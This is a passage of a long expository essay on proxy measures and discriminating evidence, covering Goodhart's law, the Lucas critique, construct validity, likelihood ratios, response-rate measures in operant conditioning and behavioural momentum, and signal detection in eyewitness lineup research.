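# Measuring the wrong dimension: convenient quantities and the measures that tell explanations apart

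## What it means to measure the wrong thing

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of the one they care about, which is called the target. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and economists use national income as a proxy for how well people live. Governments often rely on proxies too. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* describes a social indicator as a set of statistics that serves as a proxy for something nobody can measure directly.

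A proxy can fail because people have a reason to push it up or down, or because it doesn't separate the explanations being compared even when nobody is manipulating it. These two failures are easy to confuse. Suppose a doctor takes a patient's temperature to find out whether an infection is viral or bacterial. Both kinds of infection commonly cause fever, so a high temperature does little to settle the question, and a more precise thermometer would not help. Temperature is an uninformative measure for this question. A laboratory culture that grows bacteria in one case and nothing in the other is a discriminating measure, because its expected values differ between the rival explanations.

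Suppose a school's marks do track learning, but the ministry starts to pay teachers by their pupils' marks. The teachers drill the likely questions, and marks rise faster than learning does. This is proxy failure, in which the gap between a proxy and its target grows as people reward the proxy or select for it. Any process, human or mechanical, that favours higher scores puts optimisation pressure on the measure. If the ministry stops paying by marks, they may track learning again, whereas removing every incentive in the hospital would not remove the doctor's need for the culture.

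The best-known sayings about bad measures all concern proxy failure, and people quote them even in cases where nobody optimised anything.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The most famous of the sayings began as a joke about monetary policy. When Charles Goodhart was a young adviser at the Bank of England, the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money, the amount people hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the relationship looked quite stable for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3), which includes interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure, largely because its staff could trace changes in it to the credit behind them.

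The Bank then used his estimates, published in 1970, as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending. If the demand for money was stable and responded to interest rates, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. After the reform in 1971, banks began to compete hard for deposits, and at times paid such high interest that a well-placed borrower could arguably profit by depositing borrowed money. In 1972 and 1973, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart's equation for broad money broke down within a couple of years, though the one for narrow money held. Critics blamed the surge on lax policy, but Goodhart attributes a large part of it to the change of regime.

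Goodhart describes what happened internationally in a first-person encyclopaedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks were adopting monetary targets, and each tended to pick the monetary aggregate that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the worst affected were those of the aggregates the central banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and claims only "limited empirical observation" in its support.

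The comparison between chosen and unchosen aggregates is a good one because those years also brought an oil shock and a property boom and bust, which should have upset monetary relationships generally, whether or not a central bank had picked them. Another possible explanation is that central banks pick the relationship that has looked steadiest, and some of that steadiness was luck that would not last. But that would make the chosen aggregate about as steady as the others, not the worst of them.

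The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law for social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he had presented at a conference in Hungary in 1974. He argued that the more heavily decision-makers use a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes beyond Goodhart because it says that the process being measured gets worse along with the indicator.

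Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the anecdotes are specific. When some American police departments were pressed to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved, officers put off recording complaints until they had solved them. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other burglaries, including, it seems, some they had not committed. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Soviet factories made the heaviest products when planners judged them by the weight of their output, and the easiest products when planners counted items, so switching from one easy measure to another only changed how production was distorted. Campbell still allowed that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, and he attributed the damage to making the scores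 the goal.

The wording people usually quote comes from a later paper, Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." ("Target" here means the number people aim at, which is called the proxy in measurement.) Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and claims more, since he described only a tendency. His hedge is worth keeping, since *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023), which proposes a general theory of proxy failure, notes that the failure is often only partial.

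### The Lucas critique

Goodhart offered no deeper analysis of why regularities break. The economist Robert Lucas did, and *Goodhart’s law* treats the two ideas as having the same core. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), begins with the way economists then compared policies. They described the economy by an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy in period t, x stands for policies and other outside influences, ε is a random shock, and θ is a set of fixed numbers that the economists estimate from past data. To compare two policies, they ran the equation forward with different values of x.

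This works only if θ stays the same when x changes, and Lucas saw no reason to expect that. The numbers in θ summarise how households and firms behave. Their behaviour depends on what they expect, which depends on the policy, so a new policy changes θ as well as x.

His treatment of the Phillips curve, the observed link between higher inflation and higher output or employment, shows the step in detail. Lucas imagines many suppliers, each of whom sees the price of his own good but not the general price level. When his price goes up, he cannot tell whether demand has shifted towards his good, in which case he should produce more, or whether all prices have risen, in which case he has no reason to. He makes the best guess he can from past experience and responds a little. In the simplest version, adding up all the suppliers gives

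output = trend + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and people are used to inflation of 2 per cent. Output is then 1 per cent above trend in years when inflation happens to reach 4 per cent, and 1 per cent below trend in years of zero inflation. An economist who plots those years finds a steady line, extends it, and concludes that inflation of 6 per cent would raise output to 2 per cent above trend. The government therefore aims for 6 per cent. Once suppliers expect that rate, the bracket is zero and output returns to trend.

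The line described the past well, but it held only while suppliers kept guessing at the general price level from a history of 2 per cent inflation. *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) makes the same point about the regularities Goodhart had in mind, which are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Goodhart's own equation, for example, described how depositors behaved while their banks operated under lending controls, which were later removed.

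The resulting errors can be large. Lucas roughly estimated that an investment tax credit that typically lasts one year and then lapses for five would stimulate investment about four and a half times as much as the same credit would if firms expected it to be permanent, because firms have reason to buy before a temporary credit lapses. He thought a more realistic model would lower the ratio somewhat.

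Before the government acts, an economy with a permanent trade-off between inflation and output can produce the same line as an economy full of Lucas's suppliers. The closeness of the fit therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, even though nobody has gamed it. Lucas granted that the large models of his day forecast well in the short run, but he denied that this was evidence about what a new policy would do. Comparing b across economies can help distinguish the explanations. On Lucas's account, b should be smaller where overall demand is more volatile, because suppliers there have learned to attribute price rises to general inflation. He had already used that prediction to test the theory on data from different countries.

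### Construct validity

Lucas's economist knew what inflation and output were, but a psychologist measuring anxiety cannot observe it directly to check the score. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property that its users claim it measures. A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They use "construct" to mean an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume is reflected in test performance. The question of construct validity arises whenever no single criterion is good enough to define the attribute.

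Their main example is hypothetical. Test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, the correlation is enough. But if the tester offers it as evidence that X measures proneness to anxiety, it could also be explained by X measuring academic aspiration, since ambitious students might sweat when they fail. To separate the two explanations, the tester could threaten the students with an economic loss, where academic ambition should matter much less.

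Cronbach and Meehl then add more imaginary findings. X correlates 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair people's thinking and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or value-orientation. They use the near-zero correlations to reject the rival explanation, academic aspiration, which should correlate with at least some of those things. Collecting only more correlations between X and exam stress would not have tested that explanation.

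On this view, the case for a test rests on a whole pattern of relations, interpreted using a theory. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed a simpler condition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004): a test is valid for an attribute if variation in the attribute causes variation in the score. Correlations are then evidence about validity but not part of its definition. The difference matters because correlations are so common. Among growing children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but learning new words does not make children's feet grow. Cronbach and Meehl also recognized this kind of problem, noting that an intelligence-test item that correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect.

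The causal condition makes a tester's claim clearer but leaves much the same work to do, because a causal claim also needs observations that would have come out differently if it were false. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have done that work in the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. He adds that without valid measures even replicable results are uninformative. For example, a laboratory could repeat the sweating experiment twenty times and get 0.50 every time without learning whether its measure is valid.

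### Likelihood ratios

John Platt's essay "Strong Inference" (1964) argues in general terms for choosing observations that exclude hypotheses. The researcher first sets out the rival explanations, then looks for an experiment whose possible results would each rule some of them out. Few real observations rule out an explanation completely, so it helps to measure how strongly a result favors one explanation over another. The likelihood ratio does this by dividing the probability of the result under one explanation by its probability under the other. Multiplying the odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the odds after the result.

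Suppose explanations A and B start out equally likely, and measure M reads "high" with probability 0.9 under both. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 for a high reading and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for a low one, so neither reading changes the odds. Even after a hundred readings, A and B are still equally likely. Yet someone could easily mistake M for a good instrument, because it gives the same reading nine times in ten.

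Measure D reads "high" with probability 0.8 if explanation A is true and 0.2 if explanation B is true. Each high reading multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4, so three of them take even odds to 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98.5 per cent. A low reading divides the odds by 4, so two high readings and one low one take even odds to 4 to 1. These figures assume that the readings are independent of one another given the explanation, so copies of the same reading count only once.

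M is useless only for choosing between A and B. If there were an explanation C under which M read high one time in ten, a single high reading would favour A over C by 9 to 1. A field may therefore have very good reasons to trust a measure it adopted to settle an old dispute, and keep reporting it after the question has changed.

The same arithmetic describes proxy failure. Suppose people are rewarded for high readings on D and learn to produce them even where B is true. D now reads high with probability 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B. The ratio has fallen from 4 to 1.5, and three high readings give odds of about 3.4 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. This is a partial failure, because high readings still favour A, but anyone who keeps using the old figures will be far too confident. If the rewards continue until high readings are equally common under both explanations, D is no better than M. Reducing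 the rewards might restore D, which once told the explanations apart, but it would do nothing for M.

Summarizing data can also lose information. A summary cannot separate explanations better than the raw data can. Many different patterns in the raw data give the same summary value, and that value's likelihood ratio is a weighted average of the patterns' likelihood ratios, so it can never be more extreme than the most extreme of them.

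Imagine an experiment in which every session yields one high and one low reading. The high reading comes first in 80 per cent of sessions under explanation A and in 20 per cent under explanation B. The order of the readings in a session therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, in favour of A if the high reading comes first and in favour of B if the low one does. The number of high readings is always one under both explanations, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A researcher who stored only the totals could not recover the order, and recording more sessions in the same way would not help to tell A from B. A total can be enough in other cases. With measure D, the readings are independent and their order carries no information, so the number of high readings is all that anyone needs. Whether a total is enough depends on how the explanations differ, which should be checked before the raw data are discarded.

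### Why convenient measures persist

It can still be reasonable to use a convenient measure. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who gives applicants a test with blocks. He doesn't care about skill with blocks, only that the score predicts something he does care about, so he need not know what ability the test draws on. Finding out why it works would cost money and might not change whom he hires. Lucas similarly thought that his objection mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasting. And if the doctor would send the patient home to rest with either infection, a thermometer reading that takes minutes is more useful to her than a culture that takes days.

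Another advantage of easy counts is that different people can make them in the same way. A government can compare this year with last year using an unemployment rate or a cost-of-living index, but not using a careful case study of a few households. Wide use also does not always ruin a number. Campbell thought that the American census and cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, and wanted researchers to study the institutions behind them to learn why. He also observed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, despite all the precautions around voting. He attributed this to politicians having had little use for the census figures until recently.

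The choice of what to count is more likely to mislead. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, points out that the parts of a goal that are easiest to quantify are the most likely to end up in the proxy, so any later distortion falls on the parts that are hard to quantify, where people are slow to see it. People also tend to extend a measure beyond the modest purpose it was adopted for. The employer's block test may be fine for hiring but still be poor evidence that his workers are intelligent. The Bank of England had a sensible, practical reason for preferring broad money, but the equation for narrow money was the one that survived the reform. Nobody could have predicted that from the 1970 estimates, in which both equations looked stable.

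## Responses per minute in animal learning experiments

An operant chamber, or Skinner box, is a small enclosure in which an animal can make a simple response, such as pressing a lever or pecking a lit key, and sometimes gets food for it. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner invented it to study how behaviour changes with its consequences. The equipment counts responses automatically, and psychologists have long treated the number per minute as a measure of response strength, or how firmly training has established the response.

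Animal psychologists before Skinner mostly reported group averages, such as how many rats turned left in a maze. Staddon (2016) points out in *Where Operant Conditioning Went Wrong* that those averages hid what each animal did and when. Skinner's recorder drew a line that rose with every response, so an experimenter could follow a single animal in real time.

A reinforcer is a consequence, usually food, that makes the response before it more frequent, and a schedule is the rule for delivering it. On a ratio schedule, food depends on the number of responses, so a rat on a fixed ratio of 10 gets a pellet for every tenth press. On an interval schedule, the animal gets food for its first response after a certain time has passed. If the times vary around an average of one minute, the schedule is called variable-interval (VI) 1-minute.

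Variable-interval (VI) schedules became the standard tool. An animal on a VI schedule earns about the same amount of food even if it slows down moderately, so the experimenter can keep the food supply steady. The animal also responds evenly, without long pauses or sudden bursts. Staddon argues that this evenness made the VI schedule seem to measure the probability of a response, which Skinner thought was what psychologists should measure. That made it easy to treat response rate as response strength. Skinner called strength "a basic concept in the analysis of operant behavior" in *Upon Further Reflection*, although he thought everyday English had no good word for it.

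### How schedules change the rate

Animals respond faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when they earn food equally often on both. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, doubt that the faster response is stronger, since the two schedules shape different ways of responding. An experimenter can also train an animal to respond slowly by giving it food only when it has waited, say, ten seconds since its last response. A pigeon that has mastered this rule pecks slowly, but so does one that has learned very little or isn't hungry.

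Schedules like these create an incentive to change the measure itself, as paying teachers by exam marks does. But rate is a doubtful measure of strength even on a plain VI schedule. In a 1961 experiment cited by Nevin and Grace, Keesey and Kling varied the amount of food on VI schedules and found that response rates hardly changed. When three signals, each for a different amount, alternated within a session, the animals did respond faster for more food. So whether a larger reward raised the rate depended on whether the animal also encountered other amounts in the same session.

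Staddon draws a similar lesson from a simplified version of a 1961 study by George Reynolds. One pigeon pecks a red key on a VI 30-second schedule and another pecks a green key on a VI 15-second schedule. Food is plentiful, so both birds peck fast and at about the same rate. The experimenter then alternates each key with a yellow one on a VI 15-second schedule. Only the colours change for the green-key bird. The other bird slows down on red, although the red schedule has not changed, and pecks yellow faster than the green-key bird does. If rate measured strength, pecking at red would have become weaker while its own reward stayed the same, and the same yellow schedule would have produced two different strengths.

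### Bouts and pauses

Animals often respond in bouts, with pauses between them. Two pigeons can each peck 40 times a minute, one in 4 bouts of 10 pecks and the other in 8 bouts of 5. The second bird starts pecking twice as often but stops after half as many pecks, and responses per minute don't show this difference.

The times between pecks differ, however. If pecks within a bout come half a second apart, the first bird has 36 short intervals, which take up 18 seconds, and 4 pauses of 10.5 seconds, which fill the rest of the minute. The second bird has 32 short intervals and 8 pauses of 5.5 seconds. The average interval is 1.5 seconds for both birds, so averaging the intervals gives no more information than counting the pecks. The distribution of intervals does distinguish the birds, because pauses make up a tenth of the first bird's intervals and a fifth of the second bird's.

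Real intervals vary, so researchers have to estimate the two kinds from a mixture. A common model has three parameters: the response rate within bouts (w), the rate at which a pausing animal starts a new bout (b), and the probability that the animal stops after any given response (q). The proportion of intervals longer than t is then

(1 − q)e^(−wt) + q e^(−bt)

On a logarithmic scale, this falls steeply at first, as the short intervals run out, and then follows a shallower straight line made up almost entirely of pauses. The slope of that line gives b. If we extend the line back to t = 0, it meets the axis at q, and the average bout has 1/q responses. For the two pigeons, q would be 0.1 and 0.2, which recovers their bouts of 10 and 5 responses.

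Shull, Gaynor and Grimes (2001), in *Response rate viewed as engagement bouts*, applied this method to rats that poked a lighted key with their noses for food pellets. They tried four changes that they expected to raise the total response rate, and all four did:

- giving food on a VI 1-minute schedule instead of a VI 4-minute one
- giving four pellets at a time instead of one
- making all of the food depend on nose-poking, instead of a quarter of it
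- requiring some extra pokes, nine on average, after each interval had run out

The first three changes made the rats start bouts more often, while the extra-pokes requirement made each bout longer. A researcher who saw only the higher total could not have told whether the rats were returning to the key more often or staying longer each time.

The distinction is useful for testing drugs, because a drug might slow an animal's pressing by making it less interested in the food or by making it clumsy. Brackney, Cheung and colleagues (2011), in *The Isolation of Motivational, Motoric, and Schedule Effects on Operant Performance*, tried to distinguish these effects by changing hunger and physical effort directly. Six rats pressed two levers for sucrose. One was near the floor and took 0.05 newtons of force to press, while the other took 0.78 newtons and was so high that the rats had to rear up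 to reach it. Overall response rates did not differ reliably between the levers, but the distribution of intervals between presses did. The harder lever lengthened the minimum time between presses and made the rats start bouts of pressing less often.

A day without food raised the overall rate only by making the rats start bouts more often. Requiring five presses instead of one at the end of each interval also raised the overall rate, but it did so by making bouts longer and denser, while bouts began less often. Brackney and colleagues therefore suggest that a drug that changes only the rate of starting bouts is acting on motivation, and that a longer minimum time between presses points to an effect on movement. The results for hunger and for extra presses mostly agree with those of Shull's group, but the study used only six rats and a single session without food, so this way of interpreting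 drug effects is promising but not yet established.

*Human free-operant performance varies with a concurrent task* reports similar results in people, comparing ratio and interval schedules with the same rate of reinforcement. Participants doing a second task at the same time responded faster within bouts on the ratio schedule than on the interval schedule, but did not start bouts more often. Participants without a second task showed no such difference within bouts.

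Pigeons fit the model less well than the arithmetic above might suggest. *Concurrent performance as bouts of behavior* reports that earlier attempts to find the bent line in their key pecking failed. The study gave four pigeons a second key that also produced food. For three of them, the line stayed roughly straight and bent only when the experimenters delayed food after each switch between keys. The total may therefore leave out less about a pigeon on an ordinary schedule than about a rat.

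### Resistance to change

Bout analysis splits the response rate into parts, but an animal's undisturbed behaviour may not show how strong the response is at all. Nevin and Grace compare response strength to steel rods in a concrete wall. An observer can't see the rods from outside, but can find out whether there are any, and how many, by loading the wall until it gives way. Nevin proposed in 1974 that response strength should likewise mean resistance to change, or how well responding holds up when disrupted.

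Nevin's first experiment used hungry pigeons and two signals that alternated within each session. The birds earned about 60 food deliveries an hour during one signal and about 20 during the other. Once their pecking was steady, Nevin gave them free food in the breaks between signals, at a different rate in each test, and measured how far their pecking fell. He expressed the result as the logarithm of the new pecking rate divided by the earlier one, so that a fall from 100 to 50 per cent counts the same as a fall from 50 to 25. Plotted against the amount of free food, this measure had a slope of −0.10 for the richer signal and −0.15 for the leaner one, which means that pecking was more resistant to the free food during the signal with more frequent food.

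This experiment alone doesn't show that rate is a bad measure, because the birds also pecked somewhat faster during the richer signal. To separate rate from resistance, an experimenter has to make them move in opposite directions. Nevin, Tota and colleagues (1990), in *Alternative reinforcement increases resistance to change*, did this with free food. Their pigeons pecked for food on the same VI schedule during two signals, and during one of them extra food also arrived whether or not the bird pecked. The birds pecked more slowly during that signal, either because free food weakens the habit of pecking or because it reduces how much the bird needs to peck now, while strengthening the link between the signal and food. Both explanations predict a lower rate, so the rate doesn't show which is right.

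The experimenters then disrupted the pecking, either by feeding the birds before the session or by stopping the food altogether (extinction). The birds had been pecking at a higher rate during the signal without free food, but that rate fell faster and ended up below the rate during the signal with free food.

A second experiment quantified the two effects. Pigeons could peck a right-hand key during three signals. Pecking it produced food 15 times an hour during signals A and B, and 60 times an hour during signal C. During signal A, pecking a left-hand key produced food another 45 times an hour, for a total of 60.

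Richard Herrnstein had proposed an equation in 1970 for the response rate in such situations:

B = k × r / (r + r₀)

where r is how often the response earns food, r₀ is how often the animal gets rewards from anything else, and k is the highest rate it could reach. If k is 100 pecks a minute and the chamber supplies the equivalent of 10 other rewards an hour, the equation gives 60 pecks a minute for B (15/25), about 86 for C (60/70), and about 21 for A (15/70), where the left key adds 45 to the denominator. The pigeons' actual rates came in that order, with C highest and A lowest. But when the experimenters disrupted the pecking, right-key responding was more resistant during A than during B, and about as resistant as during C. Nevin and Grace conclude that the rate depends on how much of the available reward the response itself earns, and resistance on the total reward that goes with the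 signal.

When Nevin later combined the two-signal experiments from his laboratory, the ratio of resistance between the signals rose roughly as the ratio of their food rates to the power 0.35, with a good deal of scatter. By that estimate, tripling the food rate makes responding about 1.5 times as resistant.

The free-food result also occurs in species other than pigeons, which tend to peck at any light that signals food. Other researchers repeated it with rats that pressed levers, adults with intellectual disabilities who sorted objects until someone switched on a television, and college students who did a typing task and then received a puzzle book.

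Response rate can also mislead in clinics, where therapists often treat severe problem behaviour by rewarding an alternative behaviour. Podlesnik and DeLeon (2015) warn that these rewards could reduce the problem behaviour while making it more persistent and more likely to return. A therapist who counted only incidents per hour would see improvement but miss any added risk of relapse. Clinical researchers have tested several remedies, including rewarding the alternative behaviour less often and continuing treatment for longer. Mitteer, Fisher and colleagues (2026) brought together 24 data sets on these strategies in *Relative effects of four resurgence‐mitigation strategies informed by behavioral momentum theory*.

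Resistance also has to be measured carefully. Skinner at first measured response strength by the number of responses an animal made in extinction. Nevin reanalysed extinction data in 1988 and argued that such totals confound an animal's initial level of responding with how quickly that responding declines. Suppose one rat makes 100 responses in its first session without food and half as many in each session after that, while another starts at 40 and loses a quarter each time. Their totals approach 200 and 160, so the first rat would score as more persistent even though its responding declines faster.

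Extinction had posed a particular problem for Nevin's behavioural momentum theory. Animals that got food for only some of their responses often go on responding longer in extinction than animals that got food for every one, although under the theory more food should make responding more resistant. Separating the starting level from the speed of decline solves part of this problem. Nevin and Grace also assume that an animal used to getting food for every response meets a larger change when the food stops. This is plausible, but it means that extinction does more than disrupt responding, and that how steeply responding falls depends partly on how different the test is from training.

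The theory has other exceptions. Several experimenters who used drugs as the disruptor found no difference in persistence between richer and leaner signals, and there also seems to be no difference when the disruptor is food delivered during the signals rather than between them. There is less evidence from people. *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change* describes an experiment in which undergraduates clicked a mouse for points worth money. Only three completed it, and two were more persistent where more points had been available. Craig (2017) adds that all the research behind the theory had tested animals after long training at stable food rates, so it showed little about how quickly resistance builds up.

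One apparent exception to the theory turned out to support it. In a later experiment in the 1974 series, responding that Nevin had trained to be slow seemed more resistant to change than responding he had trained to be fast, even with equal food. Fath (1981), in *Response Rate, Latency, and Resistance to Change*, refined the procedure and found no such difference, which agreed with an earlier replication. Resistance again depended on how often food came, not on how fast the animal had learned to respond.

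### Drug self-administration

Researchers who study addiction let animals press a lever for small infusions of a drug. The rate of pressing can be a misleading measure of how much the animal wants the drug, because it typically rises and then falls as the dose in each infusion increases. Animals have little reason to press for a very small dose. A large dose lasts longer, so the animal needs fewer infusions, and it may also make pressing difficult. The same response rate can therefore occur at both a low dose and a high one.

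The following invented figures are for a rat that has to press ten times for each infusion.

| Dose per infusion (mg) | Presses per hour | Drug taken per hour (mg) | Presses per mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 100 | 1.25 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 240 | 6 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 9 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose that a possible treatment for addiction cuts a rat's presses at the 0.25 mg dose from 240 to 100 an hour. The treatment may have halved the drug's effect, so that 0.25 mg now acts like 0.125 mg. Or it may have made the drug four times as potent, so that 0.25 mg acts like 1 mg, which a doctor would not want. Testing at 0.125 mg, rather than for longer at 0.25 mg, would help distinguish these explanations, because the rat should press fewer than 100 times an hour if the drug has become weaker and about 180 times if it has become stronger.

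Another method is the progressive-ratio schedule, on which each infusion requires more presses than the one before until the animal stops pressing. The last ratio it completes is called the breakpoint. The breakpoint measures how hard the animal will work for one more infusion, so a larger dose can raise it even where that dose lowers the ordinary response rate. A treatment that makes pressing tiring could also lower the breakpoint, so it doesn't measure motivation alone. Brackney and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which rats on a progressive-ratio schedule paused longer before each run of presses, and pressed more slowly during the run, when the lever was higher and stiffer.

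Demand analysis treats the number of presses per milligram as a price and measures how intake changes as the price rises. In the table, intake falls steadily from 10 to 1.25 mg an hour as the price rises from 10 to 80 presses. The rate of pressing is price multiplied by intake, which explains the upside-down U. Doubling the price from 10 to 20 cuts intake by only a tenth, so the rat presses more, but doubling it from 40 to 80 cuts intake by almost four-fifths, so the rat presses less. How little intake falls as the price rises is a better guide to how much the rat values the drug than its rate of pressing at any one price.

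### Disputes over response strength

Killeen and Hall (2001) defended response rate as a measure in *The principal components of response strength*. They found that several measures of responding share a common component, which overall response rate reflected perfectly in their model, with a loading of 1.0. They concluded that researchers could use rates with assurance that they are "correlated with a fundamental underlying factor". This is a good reason to keep using peck rate to test whether a pigeon responds more when it is hungrier.

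Agreement between response rate and other measures is weaker support for using rate to choose between explanations, because how closely measures agree depends partly on what the experimenter varies. Three of the four changes that Shull's group made raised both the total response rate and the rate of starting bouts, so an experiment limited to those three would have made the two rates look interchangeable. The 1990 experiment that gave pigeons free food shows that response rate and resistance to change can move in opposite directions.

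*Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* raises another objection to Killeen and Hall: if the overall rate is an error-free indicator of response strength, then strength is just another name for rate, and the concept adds nothing. Simon and colleagues (2020) go further, arguing that the concept is unnecessary and may do harm because it draws attention away from patterns of behaviour over longer periods. Palmer (2021), in *On Response Strength and the Concept of Response Classes*, defends it as a useful summary of what reinforcement does, especially for interpreting complex human behaviour, where many influences act at once and nobody can work out the probability of each response. Staddon accepts that the idea might survive, but only with a theory of what controls a response. He thinks such a theory was slow to come because Skinner had persuaded his followers that they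 didn't need theories of learning.

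## Percent correct and hit rates in memory, reasoning and eyewitness research

Psychologists who study memory and reasoning usually count correct answers. A participant decides whether a word was on an earlier list, whether an argument is valid, or whether a face belongs to a thief. The researcher reports the percentage of correct decisions, or the hit rate, which is how often the participant said yes when yes was right. Both scores depend on how well people can tell the cases apart and on how readily they say yes. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out for psychologists in a 1966 book, measures the two separately.

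### Signal detection theory

Suppose the police show a witness one person and ask whether he is the thief. Identifying a guilty person is a hit, and identifying an innocent one is a false alarm. The theory assumes that every face seems familiar to some degree, and that the witness says yes if the familiarity exceeds a threshold. Guilty people seem more familiar on average, but some witnesses got a poor look at the thief, and some innocent people resemble him. So no threshold can produce a hit for every guilty person without also producing some false alarms.

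In the simplest version, familiarity follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with the same spread for guilty and innocent people. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias is the witness's general readiness to say yes, which depends on where the threshold lies. If innocent faces have an average familiarity of 0 and the threshold is c, then

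false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

hit rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A higher threshold lowers both rates. A better memory raises d′, and with it the hit rate, without changing the false alarm rate.

The following table applies these equations to three imaginary witnesses who all have a d′ of 1.5. The percent correct values hold if half of the people they see are guilty.

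| Witness | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Hits ÷ false alarms | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.52 | 84% | 30% | 2.8 | 77% |
| Cautious | 1.28 | 59% | 10% | 5.9 | 74% |
| Very cautious | 2.33 | 20% | 1% | 20 | 60% |

All three witnesses discriminate equally well, but the very cautious one has the highest ratio of hits to false alarms and the lowest percent correct. A researcher who used either score could mistake a difference in caution for a difference in memory.

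If we plot hit rates against false alarm rates, the three witnesses fall on a single curve, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which rises steeply from the bottom left corner and flattens towards the top right. Changing a witness's threshold moves them along the curve, while a better memory puts them on a higher one. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake. For a d′ of 1.5 the area is about 0.86, which means that a randomly chosen guilty person's face will seem more familiar than a randomly chosen innocent person's about 86% of the time.

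Researchers can draw an ROC curve by asking people how confident they are in their identifications. The researchers first count only the identifications made with the highest confidence, which is like setting a very strict threshold, then add those made at each lower level of confidence in turn. Each step gives another point on the curve. Doctors have compared diagnostic tests in this way since the 1970s. Unlike calculating d′ from a single pair of rates, this method doesn't require assuming the bell curves.

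An ROC curve can also be used to check other measures of accuracy. Points with the same ratio of hits to false alarms lie on a straight line through the bottom left corner. Points with the same difference between hits and false alarms lie on a line with a slope of 1, and so do points with the same percent correct when half the cases are positive. If people's results follow a bent curve when their caution changes but their ability doesn't, each of these scores will change even though accuracy hasn't. In studies of memory and perception, the curves are nearly always bent.

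### Sequential lineups

A police lineup contains one suspect, who may or may not be guilty, and several fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. In a typical experiment, participants watch a staged crime and then look at a lineup of photographs. Half of the lineups include the culprit, and the others have an innocent suspect in his place. Researchers count choosing the guilty suspect as a hit and choosing the innocent suspect as a false alarm. Choosing a filler is also a mistake, but researchers usually treat it like choosing no one because it puts nobody at risk of conviction.

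In a traditional, simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all the photographs together. In 1985 Lindsay and Wells proposed a sequential lineup, in which the witness decides about each photograph before seeing the next. They thought witnesses who see all the faces together tend to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even when he isn't in the lineup. A witness who sees one face at a time has to compare it with memory instead.

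*Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* (Wixted and Mickes, 2018) gives the rates from that first experiment. The sequential lineup cut false alarms from 42 to 17 per cent and hits only from 57 to 50 per cent. The ratio of hits to false alarms, which eyewitness researchers call the diagnosticity ratio, therefore rose from 1.36 to 2.94. If half of all suspects are guilty, an identified suspect has a 58 per cent chance of being guilty with the simultaneous lineup and a 75 per cent chance with the sequential lineup.

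Many later studies found the same pattern. *Sequential Lineup Presentation* cites pooled data from 2,753 participants, in which the sequential procedure lowered false positives from 45 to 20 per cent and correct identifications from 53 to 42 per cent. In 2011 Steblay, Dysart and Wells published a meta-analysis of 72 tests from 23 laboratories, with 13,143 participants. They found an average diagnosticity ratio of 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones, and concluded that the sequential lineup was better.

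Police forces had already begun to act on this research. The International Association of Chiefs of Police recommended sequential lineups in 2006. By 2013, about 30 per cent of American police agencies had adopted them, some alongside the simultaneous lineup, according to a survey by the Police Executive Research Forum. Canada and the United Kingdom also adopted versions of them. But *Sequential vs. Simultaneous Lineups*, a review of the methods and data, warned that recommending the procedure might be premature because researchers did not understand well when it worked better.

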